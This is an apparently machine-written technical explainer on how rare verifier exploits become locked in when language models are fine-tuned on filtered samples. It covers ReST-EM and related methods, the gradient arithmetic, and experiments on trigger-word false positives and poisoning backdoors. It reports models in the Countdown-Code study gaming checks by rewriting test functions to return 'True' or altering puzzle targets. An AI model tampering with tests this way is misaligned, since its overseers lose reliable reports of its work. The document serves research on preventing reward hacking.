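# Safeguards against locking in rare exploits when models are trained on filtered samples

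## How training on filtered samples works and how an exploit gets in

Filtered-sample training is a family of methods for improving a language model by training it on text that a language model has written. Developers collect many answers to each problem in a set, check every answer automatically, discard the failures and train the model further on the rest. The approach needs little human labour and suits mathematics, programming and operating computer software, where a program can check the answers.

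Training on filtered samples is vulnerable to flaws in the check that decides which answers to keep. An answer sometimes passes because of such a flaw, without doing the task, and the training step gives it the same weight as an answer that does the task, even if it appeared only once in a thousand attempts. Over a few rounds, this exploit can become the model's usual answer and persist through later training, which is called lock-in. The usual safeguards are stricter checks, audits of the kept answers, limits on near-duplicates, mixing in original data, and keeping the model close to its starting point. A more direct remedy is to weight each answer by how probable it was. Judging any of these safeguards requires knowing the training loop in some detail.

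### The sampling and filtering loop

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt therefore tend to give different outputs. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Some kinds of answer appear in half of all runs, while others appear in one run in a thousand.

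One round of filtered-sample training has four steps:

1. Sample N outputs from the model for each prompt in a training set. N is commonly somewhere between 4 and 100.
2. Run a verifier on each output. The verifier is the check that accepts or rejects a sample: a set of unit tests for a program, a matcher that compares the final answer with a stored one, or a second model acting as judge. It gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
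3. Keep the accepted outputs, which form the retained set. The share of a model's samples on a prompt that the verifier accepts is the acceptance rate for that prompt.
4. Fine-tune on the retained set by maximum likelihood. This means adjusting the model's internal weights so as to raise the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each retained output.

The updated model then generates the samples for the next round. Step 4 does not use the rejected outputs. Their probability falls only because the accepted outputs become more likely and all probabilities must add up to one.

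ReST-EM, developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), is a good example of training on filtered samples. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the current model answers prompt x with output y, and let r(x, y) be the verifier's score. The goal is to raise the acceptance rate a(x), which is the sum of r(x, y) · p(y | x) over every possible output. That sum is too large to compute, so ReST-EM uses expectation-maximization (the "EM" in its name), an old statistical technique for such problems. It works on a lower bound for the sum's logarithm. The bound contains a helper distribution q over outputs, and the algorithm alternates between improving q and improving the model.

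- The E-step holds the model fixed and picks the best q, which is q(y | x) = r(x, y) · p(y | x) / a(x). This is the model's own distribution with the rejected outputs struck out and the rest scaled up until they total one.
- The M-step holds q fixed and refits the model to it, by maximizing the average of log p(y | x) over outputs drawn from q.

When computed exactly, neither the E-step nor the M-step can lower the bound. In practice, the E-step is done by sampling outputs and filtering them, which leaves draws from q, and the M-step is ordinary fine-tuning. The algebra includes the verifier's score but no separate term for whether the output did the task, so a worthless output that the verifier accepts counts as a success throughout.

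Singh and colleagues applied this to PaLM 2, a Google model, using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. They drew 32 samples per mathematics problem and matched final answers, and drew 64 per programming problem and ran test cases. They capped the number of solutions per problem and restarted each round's fine-tuning from the original model. Repeating the process helped in mathematics, where three normal rounds reached 41.9 percent on the test problems and a single round with three times the usual samples reached 40.3 percent. On the programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round and the second round reduced performance. They thought this was probably because the model had overfitted a small problem set.

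### Relatives of the method

Other methods run much the same loop with different settings. One of them, expert iteration, comes from board games. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a slow tree search to choose moves in the game of Hex, trained a fast neural network to imitate them, used the network to guide the next search, and repeated the process. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) applied expert iteration to language models. They replaced the tree search with 96 samples per question, removed wrong and duplicate answers, and found that performance levelled off after two to four rounds.

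*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the Self-Taught Reasoner, which trains over many rounds. In each round, the model generates one answer per problem by choosing the most likely token at each step. If the answer is wrong, the model gets the right one as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that draws 100 answers per question, keeps every correct one whose equations differ from the others, adds them to the original training data and stops after one round. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of reward-ranked fine-tuning that keeps only the best-scoring of K samples per prompt and continues training the current model until the score stops rising.

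When a verifier gives only two scores, many samples can tie for the best. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, therefore keep every accepted sample and treat RAFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the same algorithm. Their results help explain why the method has lasted. They compared it with policy-gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning that updates a model on its own fresh samples in proportion to their reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RAFT averaged 52.3 percent across three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.5 percent for PPO, an older and more elaborate policy-gradient method, and 56.3 percent for GRPO, a newer one.

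Rare behaviour is much more likely to appear when more samples are drawn per question. STaR's single answer follows the model's strongest tendencies, so it would seldom include something the model does once in a thousand tries. Yuan and colleagues used GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics set with 7,473 training questions. A hundred samples on each question would produce the behaviour about 750 times before any duplicates are removed.

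### Current systems, and who does the sampling

Developers still use the method in 2026, usually as one stage among several. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent on a vision-language model for robots, describes sampling four chains of reasoning per query and keeping those that reach the right answer through reasoning a critic model rates as sound. The filter also favours queries whose retained samples agree with one another. About one million examples remained after a single round. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a computer-use agent, which operates desktop software by mouse and keyboard. They gave each task a small program that checks the machine's final state and returns success or failure. They then fine-tuned on tens of thousands of successful runs, after a judge model had masked out redundant steps.

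In the Tencent pipeline, a later checkpoint that had already been through a stage of reinforcement learning wrote the samples, and a fresh model started from the pre-training checkpoint was trained on them. The sampler can also be a different model. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, attempt long programming tasks, then trained another model on the attempts that passed every unit test. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) is closer to the textbook loop, with two rounds, four samples per scenario from the model itself, and no teacher.

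When one model generates the samples and a different model is trained on them, an exploit may be common in one model's outputs and nearly absent from the other's. The trained model can then learn an exploit it would rarely have found by itself, because the other model's samples contained it and passed the filter.

### False positives and exploits

Filtering on tests ensures correct trajectories only to the extent that the tests are sound. Zhang and colleagues write without this qualification that filtering "ensures that the retained trajectories are correct". Xue and colleagues were more cautious and searched their validators for errors before training.

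A false positive is any wrong output that the verifier accepts. An exploit is a false positive that passes because of a flaw in the verifier, without doing the task as intended. For example, a program might overwrite the test function meant to check it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which a model can do this. The model must combine given numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. The model can edit two Python files, one containing the puzzle with a blank for the expression and the other containing the function that tests the answer. It is supposed to fill in the blank, but it can exploit the setup by rewriting the test function to return "True" whatever the blank contains.

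Khalifa and colleagues sampled solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and noticed that when it found no correct expression, it occasionally altered the test or returned a hard-coded "True". They then applied the usual filter and kept whatever passed, so the retained set included tampered tests along with honest solutions. They could tell the exploits from the honest solutions because a separate program can check the arithmetic exactly, but few working pipelines have such a check.

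A solution to a word problem can be accepted because two arithmetic errors cancel and the final answer happens to match. If the aim is sound reasoning, this is also a false positive, but it is mostly harmless. The same errors will not cancel on the next problem, and the sample contains nothing the model could reuse to get other samples accepted. Overwriting the test function, by contrast, works on every puzzle with the same few lines of code.

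*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, formally distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends on nothing about the query or response except whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the response, such as a format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger only systematic errors, because it can learn to produce the property they depend on. The survey calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger "often enough to reinforce it". In filtered-sample training, once may be enough, because a single accepted sample puts the trigger into the retained set, where that sample has the same weight as any other.

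Some cases fall in between. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors that come from an existing test suite and are specific to particular tasks. If no test for a sorting function includes an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists will pass every time. The error is systematic, but the model can mainly learn a wrong solution to one problem from it. The paper also describes earlier reinforcement learning experiments on arithmetic, in which systematic false positives turned a plateau into a collapse and random ones did not. The damage in those experiments depended more on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate. A low false-positive rate is therefore weak reassurance if one trick accounts for most of the false positives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) treats training failures from systematic false positives as a special case of reward hacking, which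 means earning a high score without doing the task.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 programming prompts. The model writes a correct program in half of its attempts at 900 of them and in none of its attempts at the other 100. On every prompt, one sample in 1,000 overwrites the test function, and the verifier has no other flaw.

The acceptance rate is then 501 in 1,000 on each solvable prompt and 1 in 1,000 on each of the others. With 32 samples per prompt, the number Singh and colleagues used for mathematics, the developer draws 32,000 samples and keeps about 14,400 correct programs and 32 exploits, so exploits make up roughly 0.2 percent of the programs it keeps. About 29 of the exploits are each kept along with about 16 correct programs for the same prompt. The other three are the only accepted answers to their prompts.

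The 100 unsolved prompts are, if anything, a mild assumption, since Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for only about 5,000 of their 7,500 MATH questions. Such prompts ordinarily add nothing to filtered-sample training because none of their samples pass, but a sample that uses an exploit can pass and become training data.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general rule that an accepted output is a false positive with probability (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the model's true success rate on the prompt, ε is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output, and ρ is the acceptance rate. On the solvable prompts, α is one half, ε is 0.002 and ρ is 0.501, so 0.2 percent of accepted outputs are false positives. On the unsolved prompts, α is zero and ε equals ρ, so all of them are. The paper reports the same tendency in real data. Human experts re-marked accepted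 answers and found that the share of false positives rose with the number of attempts a prompt had needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

Sampling more on hard prompts therefore raises the risk of retaining an exploit. Xue and colleagues vary the number of attempts, making more on tasks that their agent solves unreliably. This is a sensible way to find rare honest solutions, but the 100 unsolved prompts in the example have none to find. For each of these prompts, raising N from 32 to 1,000 increases the chance of retaining at least one exploit from 3 percent to 63 percent.

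## Why a rare success is trained on as hard as a common one

An exploit with a probability of one in 1,000 is rare both among the samples and in the retained set as a whole. Fine-tuning can still make it the model's usual answer to some prompts, because fine-tuning lacks probability weighting, which would reinforce each behaviour in proportion to how often the model produces it. Policy gradient has this weighting because it draws fresh samples before each update, so it seldom reinforces a rare behaviour.

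### The distribution that exact fitting produces

Take a single prompt, and suppose that the developer has unlimited samples and that fine-tuning fits the accepted ones perfectly. The fine-tuned model then has the distribution that the E-step of ReST-EM computes. With base(y) for the base model's probability of output y, v(y) for the verifier's score and Z for the acceptance rate, it is

p(y) = base(y) · v(y) / Z.

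In *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, the blogger hr0nix derives each answer's share of the kept samples by counting. The share is the answer's probability times its chance of passing, divided by Z, the sum of those products over all answers. hr0nix also proves that, with pass-or-fail scores, a model that exactly fits the distribution of kept samples never has a lower average score than the model that generated them. As in ReST-EM, however, this is the score the verifier assigns.

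*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) treats this distribution as the ideal target for training. Of all the distributions that contain only accepted outputs, it is the closest to the base model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It also keeps the relative odds of all accepted outputs, so it preserves accepted exploits along with correct outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep these odds because they work on formal theorem proving, where a hard theorem may have only proofs that the model rarely writes, and reinforcement learning tends to eliminate such proofs.

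Dividing by the acceptance rate, Z, multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/Z, so the effect on an exploit depends on what else passed. In the running example, the acceptance rate on a solvable prompt is 0.501, so each probability roughly doubles. Correct programs go from 50 percent of all answers to 99.8 percent of accepted ones, and the exploit goes from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Correct programs remain 500 times as likely as the exploit. On an unsolved prompt, the exploit is the only output that passes, so the acceptance rate is 0.001 and the exploit's probability is multiplied by 1,000, from 0.1 percent to 100 percent.

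A second round of exact fitting would change nothing, because every output now passes and Z is 1. So on solvable prompts, the filter alone never makes the exploit common, however many rounds the developer runs. It becomes common there only if the model carries over what it learned on prompts where only the exploit passed.

### Where the weighting gets lost

Filtered-sample training does begin with probability weighting. Suppose the developer pools the accepted samples from all prompts, gives each the same weight and takes a single gradient step. An output with probability base(y) turns up in that proportion, so the expected step for a prompt is proportional to

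Σ base(y) · v(y) · ∇log p(y),

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of log p(y) equals the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y). At the start of training p and base are the same, so they cancel, and the sum becomes the gradient of Z. Policy gradient with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection has exactly this expected update. At this point a rare exploit gets no more than its share.

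Fine-tuning stops being equivalent to policy gradient when it makes repeated passes over a fixed set of samples, because after the first step those samples come from an earlier version of the model. Policy gradient would draw a new batch, in which the exploit would again be absent from most prompts. Fine-tuning reuses the same samples and raises the probability of the same exploit again. On an unsolved prompt, there is no accepted alternative to counteract that increase.

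Per-prompt quotas remove the weighting before the first step. Many developers keep a fixed number of successes per prompt, or average over a prompt's successes, so that easy prompts do not outweigh hard ones. Best-of-N selection, as in RAFT, does the same by keeping one sample per prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that averaging over the successes among N samples gives the gradient of a prompt's acceptance rate Z a weight of (1 − (1 − Z)^N)/Z, compared with 1 under plain policy gradient. With 64 samples, that weight is about 62 for an unsolved prompt in the running example and about 2 for a solvable one. In *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on a self-play method for training reasoning models, a single success among eight samples counts eight times as much as it would under plain policy gradient.

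Sampling until a success appears gives hard prompts the most weight. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) analysed a procedure that samples each question until it has a set number of successes, then fine-tunes on those. They show that it maximizes the logarithm of the acceptance rate Z, which gives each prompt a weight of 1/Z. An unsolved prompt then has a weight of 1,000, about 500 times that of a solvable one.

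Quotas and extra sampling can be useful. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, starting from about 2.5 percent correct. Most weightings that favoured prompts with low success rates brought it to about 80 percent, while GRPO and plain policy gradient levelled off near 74 percent. The choice of weighting made no noticeable difference on models that fine-tuning had already made competent. Extra weight on rare successes therefore helps most when a model still fails most of the time, which is also when an exploit is most likely to be the only success on a prompt.

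### The inverse-probability factor

The same effect appears in the gradient for a single training example. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived it for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (the "SFT" of the title), where a model learns to reproduce a given answer y*. Write π(y) for the probability that the current model gives output y. The training loss is −log π(y*), and its gradient is −∇log π(y*). Wu and colleagues rewrite this as an average over outputs that the model itself would draw:

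−∇log π(y*) = −Σ π(y) · [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] · (1/π(y)) · ∇log π(y).

Only the term for y* is nonzero, and in that term π(y) and 1/π(y) cancel, which confirms the equation. The policy gradient for a reward r(y), written as a loss, is −Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y). Fine-tuning is therefore a policy gradient in which reproducing y* exactly earns a reward of 1, with an additional weight of 1/π(y*) that grows as the answer becomes less probable.

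Wu and colleagues studied expert demonstrations, but a retained sample plays the same role once the training file is fixed. At the first step, the factor 1/π(y*) does no harm because the sample was drawn with probability π(y*), which offsets it. On later passes, the sample is always in the file, so nothing offsets the factor. Wu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss by the probability.

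The factor applies to one exact text, and almost any long text is improbable, honest or not. Lock-in depends on the total probability of the behaviour, summed over all the ways of writing it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the corresponding result for this total. If Z is the probability of success on a prompt, the average of ∇log π over successful samples is the gradient of log Z, which equals the gradient of Z divided by Z. When every success on the prompt is an exploit, Z is the probability of the exploit, and the extra weight is 1/Z.

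*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same factor and attributes "gradient explosion" to it, meaning updates so large that training becomes unstable. This claim is stronger than the algebra supports. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The fine-tuning gradient with respect to the correct token's score is one minus that token's probability, so it can't exceed 1. A rare sample and a fairly common one therefore get pushes of similar size. The factor of 1,000 is how many times smaller the push would have been under policy gradient.

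### How long a rare exploit takes to grow

A model with two outcomes shows how this difference affects training time. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, an exploit that always passes and a wrong answer that always fails. The exploit has probability p, which is set by one adjustable number, its log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Training changes z at a rate equal to the derivative, with respect to z, of the quantity the method maximizes.

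Davis and Recht identified those quantities. Plain policy gradient maximizes p, so z moves at speed p(1 − p), and p grows at a rate of about p² while it is small. Fine-tuning on successes maximizes ln p, so z moves at speed 1 − p, which is close to its maximum while p is small, and p grows at a rate of about p. GRPO lies in between. It subtracts the average reward of a prompt's samples from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is small when successes are rare, so, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out, rare successes get more weight. A lone success among 64 samples gets a normalized reward of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed.

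| Training method | Quantity maximized | Growth rate of p while small | Time for the exploit to take over | Time from p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | p² | 1/p | 1,000 |
| GRPO | 2 · arcsin(√p) | p^1.5 | 2/√p | 63 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | ln p | p | ln(1/p) | 7 |

The time units are arbitrary, and the formulas keep only the largest term. If the exploit starts at one in a million, the times become 1,000,000, 2,000 and 14. So making an exploit a thousand times rarer multiplies its growth time by 1,000 under plain policy gradient but only doubles it under fine-tuning on successes.

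Fine-tuning still requires sampling until a success turns up. If one sample in 1,000 succeeds, this takes 1,000 samples on average, and if one in a million does, it takes a million. The developer only has to do this once, because later passes over the retained set reuse the success without further sampling, however rare it was.

The exact ratios depend on the model of learning. Heckel and colleagues study one in which each update changes the output probabilities directly, with a penalty for moving far from the previous ones. In that model, plain policy gradient takes about 7 units to bring p from 0.001 to one half, and a weighting of 1/p takes about 0.7, so the gap is tenfold instead of more than a hundredfold. They also define an "effective time" that accounts for the number of samples each update needs to see a success. Measured in effective time, the three growth rates are again those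 in the table.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows this gap in an experiment with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a blind guess is right about once in 1,000 attempts. Rewarding correct guesses with plain policy gradient made almost no progress, even with a very large number of samples per image. The classifier improved steadily with ordinary maximum-likelihood training, and also with a method that used the same sparse successes as policy gradient but divided by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. The successes here were genuine, so their fast growth was welcome, but the same arithmetic would apply to exploits.

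On solvable prompts, plain policy gradient makes a rare exploit even rarer relative to correct solutions. If each output has its own adjustable score, that score rises in proportion to the output's probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. In the running example, the score for correct programs initially rises 500 times as fast as the score for the exploit, although both pass every time. The odds against the exploit therefore grow as training goes on, whereas fine-tuning to an exact fit keeps them at 500 to 1.

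Probability weighting slows the growth of a rare exploit but does not rule it out. If an exploit is the only output a verifier accepts on some prompt, every method in the table ends with all the probability on the exploit. In one reinforcement-learning run, an exploit that started at 0.09 percent took over.

### The running example with 64 samples

Drawing 64 samples per prompt instead of 32 doubles both counts. The retained set then contains about 28,800 correct programs and 64 exploits, so the share of exploits stays at 0.22 percent.

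An unsolved prompt has a 6.2 percent chance of yielding at least one exploit in 64 attempts, so about 6 of the 100 unsolved prompts enter the training set, and all their kept samples are exploits. The overall figure of 0.22 percent does not reveal these prompts.

Suppose fine-tuning fits each prompt exactly and nothing carries over between prompts. The exploit then makes up about 0.2 percent of answers on the solvable prompts, 100 percent on the six, and 0.1 percent on the remaining unsolved ones. Its average frequency across all 1,000 prompts rises from 0.1 to 0.8 percent, and the six prompts account for about three quarters of that 0.8 percent.

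Changing how the developer selects samples changes the retained set a good deal, with the same model and the same verifier:

- If the developer keeps every success, exploits make up 0.22 percent of the set.
- If the developer keeps one randomly chosen success per prompt, the set shrinks to about 906 samples, of which 8 are exploits, or 0.9 percent.
- If the developer samples each prompt until one success appears, the set has 1,000 samples, of which about 102 are exploits, or 10 percent. The 100 unsolved prompts take around 100,000 attempts between them, and every one of them ends with an exploit.

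### Evidence on trigger frequency

Reinforcement learning experiments show what happens to rare exploits when training keeps at least part of the probability weighting. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, researchers at ETH Zurich trained models to sum long decimal numbers. They altered an exact verifier so that it also accepted any output containing a chosen trigger word or phrase. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.6 percent correct with the unaltered verifier and 64.3 percent when the trigger was "Certainly". With "python" as the trigger, it fell to 0.6 percent.

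A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of reasoning that was mostly sound, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a Python program and then made up the result of running it. To measure this difference, the paper defines a trigger's conditional advantage. Each output's score is the number of standard deviations by which its true correctness exceeds the average for the same question, and the conditional advantage is the mean score of the outputs that contain the trigger. It is negative when those outputs tend to be wrong.

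The researchers then trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each of 51 three-word triggers, all of which began in 5 to 15 percent of outputs. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive advantage led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to fade away. Two of the phrases make a close comparison:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
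|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Outputs with one phrase were about as likely to be wrong as outputs with the other, and the verifier accepted all of them. The main measured difference is that one phrase was about twice as common at the start, and only that phrase took over. Probability weighting should produce this result, but there was only one run per phrase.

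*Checking the Checkers* reduces the result to a rule that the loss of accuracy follows a trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. The original paper names both factors but does not multiply them, and its examples do not fit the rule. The phrase "Add the first", with an advantage of 0.21 and a frequency of 5.1 percent, ended at 72 percent correct. Its product is small and positive, yet it did more damage than "let me verify", whose product is negative. A rare trigger associated with correct answers can spread alongside them. The rule is a useful reminder that both factors matter, but it does not predict the outcome.

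Filtered-sample training would probably affect "let me verify" differently. The models began at roughly 20 percent correct, so the altered verifier would have accepted about a quarter of all outputs, including those with the trigger. Under the formula for exact fitting, one round would raise the trigger's share from 5.9 percent to about a quarter. This figure is calculated, because the paper tested only reinforcement learning. Even the rarest phrase tested was about 50 times as frequent as the exploit in the running example. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also notes that the researchers injected the errors themselves.

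The trigger "python" had no effect in a model already tuned to follow instructions. It never appeared during training, and accuracy followed the same course as with a clean verifier. Likewise, in filtered-sample training, an exploit that never occurs in the samples cannot enter the retained set.

### Two questions for any safeguard

A safeguard can keep exploits out of the retained set, or it can change how the model is trained on those that get in. Each safeguard can therefore be judged by whether it lowers the rate at which exploits are accepted, and whether it makes the strength of training on a kept sample depend on how improbable the sample was.

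A verifier that blocked nine exploits in ten would reduce how many are accepted, but not how strongly the model is trained on any that get through. In the running example, it would cut the expected number of accepted exploits from 64 to about 6, and the expected number of prompts whose only accepted samples are exploits from about 6 to 0.6. The acceptance rate on an unsolved prompt would fall to one in 10,000, so if an exploit did get through there, exact fitting would multiply its probability by 10,000 instead of 1,000, and it would still end at 100 percent.

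## What a small share of exploits in the training set does

A rare exploit becomes a model's usual answer on solvable prompts only if it carries over from other prompts or later training amplifies it. The fullest evidence that a few exploits in the training set can have this effect comes from Countdown-Code, the environment where a model can edit the files that define and test a puzzle.

### The Countdown-Code experiment

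Khalifa and colleagues gave each answer two scores. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True", even if the model has edited the file. The true reward is 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses each of the original numbers once. An answer is an exploit if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The researchers trained the model on the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward, and used the true reward only for measurement.

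They collected about 16,000 traces from o4-mini, each with a summary of the model's reasoning and the files it edited, and kept the 15,599 with a proxy reward of 1. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 187, were exploits. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on this set for five epochs (full passes through the data), then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles.

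For comparison, eight models went through the same reinforcement learning without being fine-tuned first. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the setup. The other six got better at the puzzles, although an exploit would have earned them the same reward.

When the models were fine-tuned first, their exploit rates were still near zero at the start of reinforcement learning but began to climb within about 100 steps. The rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to exploit the setup without fine-tuning. True reward fell in both models as the exploit spread, so the exploit was replacing correct solutions that the models had been able to write.

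Exploit rates stayed low in some models: near zero throughout for Llama-3.1-8B, and below 20 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain the Llama-3.1-8B result. The effect of model size is hard to judge because they fine-tuned the smaller models in full and the larger ones with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

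One further run shows that the exploits in the training set were responsible. Khalifa and colleagues removed all of them, roughly 187 of 15,599 samples, before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning. The exploit rate stayed near zero for the whole run, even though the flaw was still there and exploiting it still earned reward. True reward settled at about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried. This model solved most puzzles, while the one trained with the exploits hardly tried to solve them.

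Fine-tuning alone did not produce lock-in. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would exploit the setup about 1.2 percent of the time, which is consistent with the near-zero rates at the start of reinforcement learning. But 1.2 percent is enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. Each step covered 32 puzzles with eight attempts each, so about three of the 256 answers would be exploits. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about once in 390 steps and, based on the growth times for GRPO, would need about 35 times as long to take over as one that started at 1.2 percent.

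The traces also came from a teacher model, o4-mini, rather than from the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained. The experiment therefore shows what accepted exploits do once they are in the retained set, but not how often exploits from a model's own samples would end up there.

### The form the exploit took

Fine-tuning seems to have determined which exploit the model used. After both stages of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the setup in 96.3 percent of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0 percent when it sampled at random. Almost every exploit replaced the test function with one that returned "True", as some of o4-mini's had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had only reinforcement learning, exploited the setup in about 60 percent of its answers, but it did so by changing the puzzle's target rather than the test function.

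One puzzle with the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57 shows the difference. The 3-billion-parameter model tried a few sums, got 175 from the last one and changed the puzzle's target to 175. The 7-billion-parameter model also failed to find a solution, then rewrote the test to accept anything and submitted an empty expression.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught a particular way of exploiting the setup. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size. They also suggest that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs to one stereotyped response, while reinforcement learning alone leaves them more varied. The evidence for this is weaker, since the smaller model changed the target in all its exploits.

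### Whether the share or the number matters

Khalifa and colleagues next tested whether the resistant models had simply been trained on too few exploits. They built training sets of 2,000 samples, replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the honest solutions with exploits, and repeated the two stages of training on three small models. The table gives the approximate exploit rate each model reached.

| Exploits among 2,000 samples | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
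|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (5%) | 80% | 40% | 19% |
| 200 or 400 (10% or 20%) | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

Exploits also took hold later with 5 percent than with 10 or 20. Khalifa and colleagues attribute these differences to the share of exploits alone, because the size of the set and the amount of training were the same in every run. But in a set of fixed size, a larger share also means more exploits, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the number. The larger numbers of exploits also exceed the roughly 187 in the full training set, so those runs must have used repeated or additional exploits.

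In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B trained on roughly 187 exploits, a share of 1.2 percent, and stayed below 20 percent. With only 100 exploits but a share of 5 percent, it reached about 80 percent. This suggests that the share matters, although the main experiment also gave the model about eight times as many honest solutions, which may have made it better at the puzzles.

Experiments on data poisoning suggest the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the trigger preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents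 made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the filtered-sample case. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000. By their fitted curve, a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number of poisoned samples needed by only three or four. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the trigger. It did so more than 80 percent of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned samples, across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes.

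Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their models needed a higher concentration of exploits because they were much smaller. This is doubtful, since 250 documents were also enough for Souly and colleagues' models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters.

The trigger is a more likely explanation. In the backdoor experiments, the clean samples did not contain the trigger, so only the poisoned samples showed the model how to respond to it, no matter how much other data there was. In Countdown-Code, honest solutions and exploits answer the same kind of prompt, so every additional honest solution competes with the exploit. This agrees with the formula for exact fitting, in which only other accepted answers to the same prompt limit an exploit's probability.

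Exploits in ordinary training data probably fall in between. o4-mini cheated when it could not find a solution, so a string of failed attempts in the reasoning could become a trigger for cheating. A model might also learn to recognize the kind of prompt it cannot solve. In the running example, exploits are the only training data for such prompts, and thousands of correct programs for other prompts would do little to counter them.

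Another difference between the studies is that Souly and colleagues tested for the backdoor directly after training on the poisoned data, while Khalifa and colleagues measured exploits after reinforcement learning, which can turn a small difference in the starting rate into a large one. The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number rose from 20 to 90.

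Planting a behaviour is also easier than locking it in. Souly and colleagues found that enough further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the Llama backdoor to near zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut how often the model switched languages to below 30 percent. The exploit in Countdown-Code persisted through training that rewarded it, but fell below 20 percent when Khalifa and colleagues penalized it during reinforcement learning. Lock-in therefore seems to depend on later training that has the same flaw or leaves the exploit alone.

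### When a model learns from its own exploits

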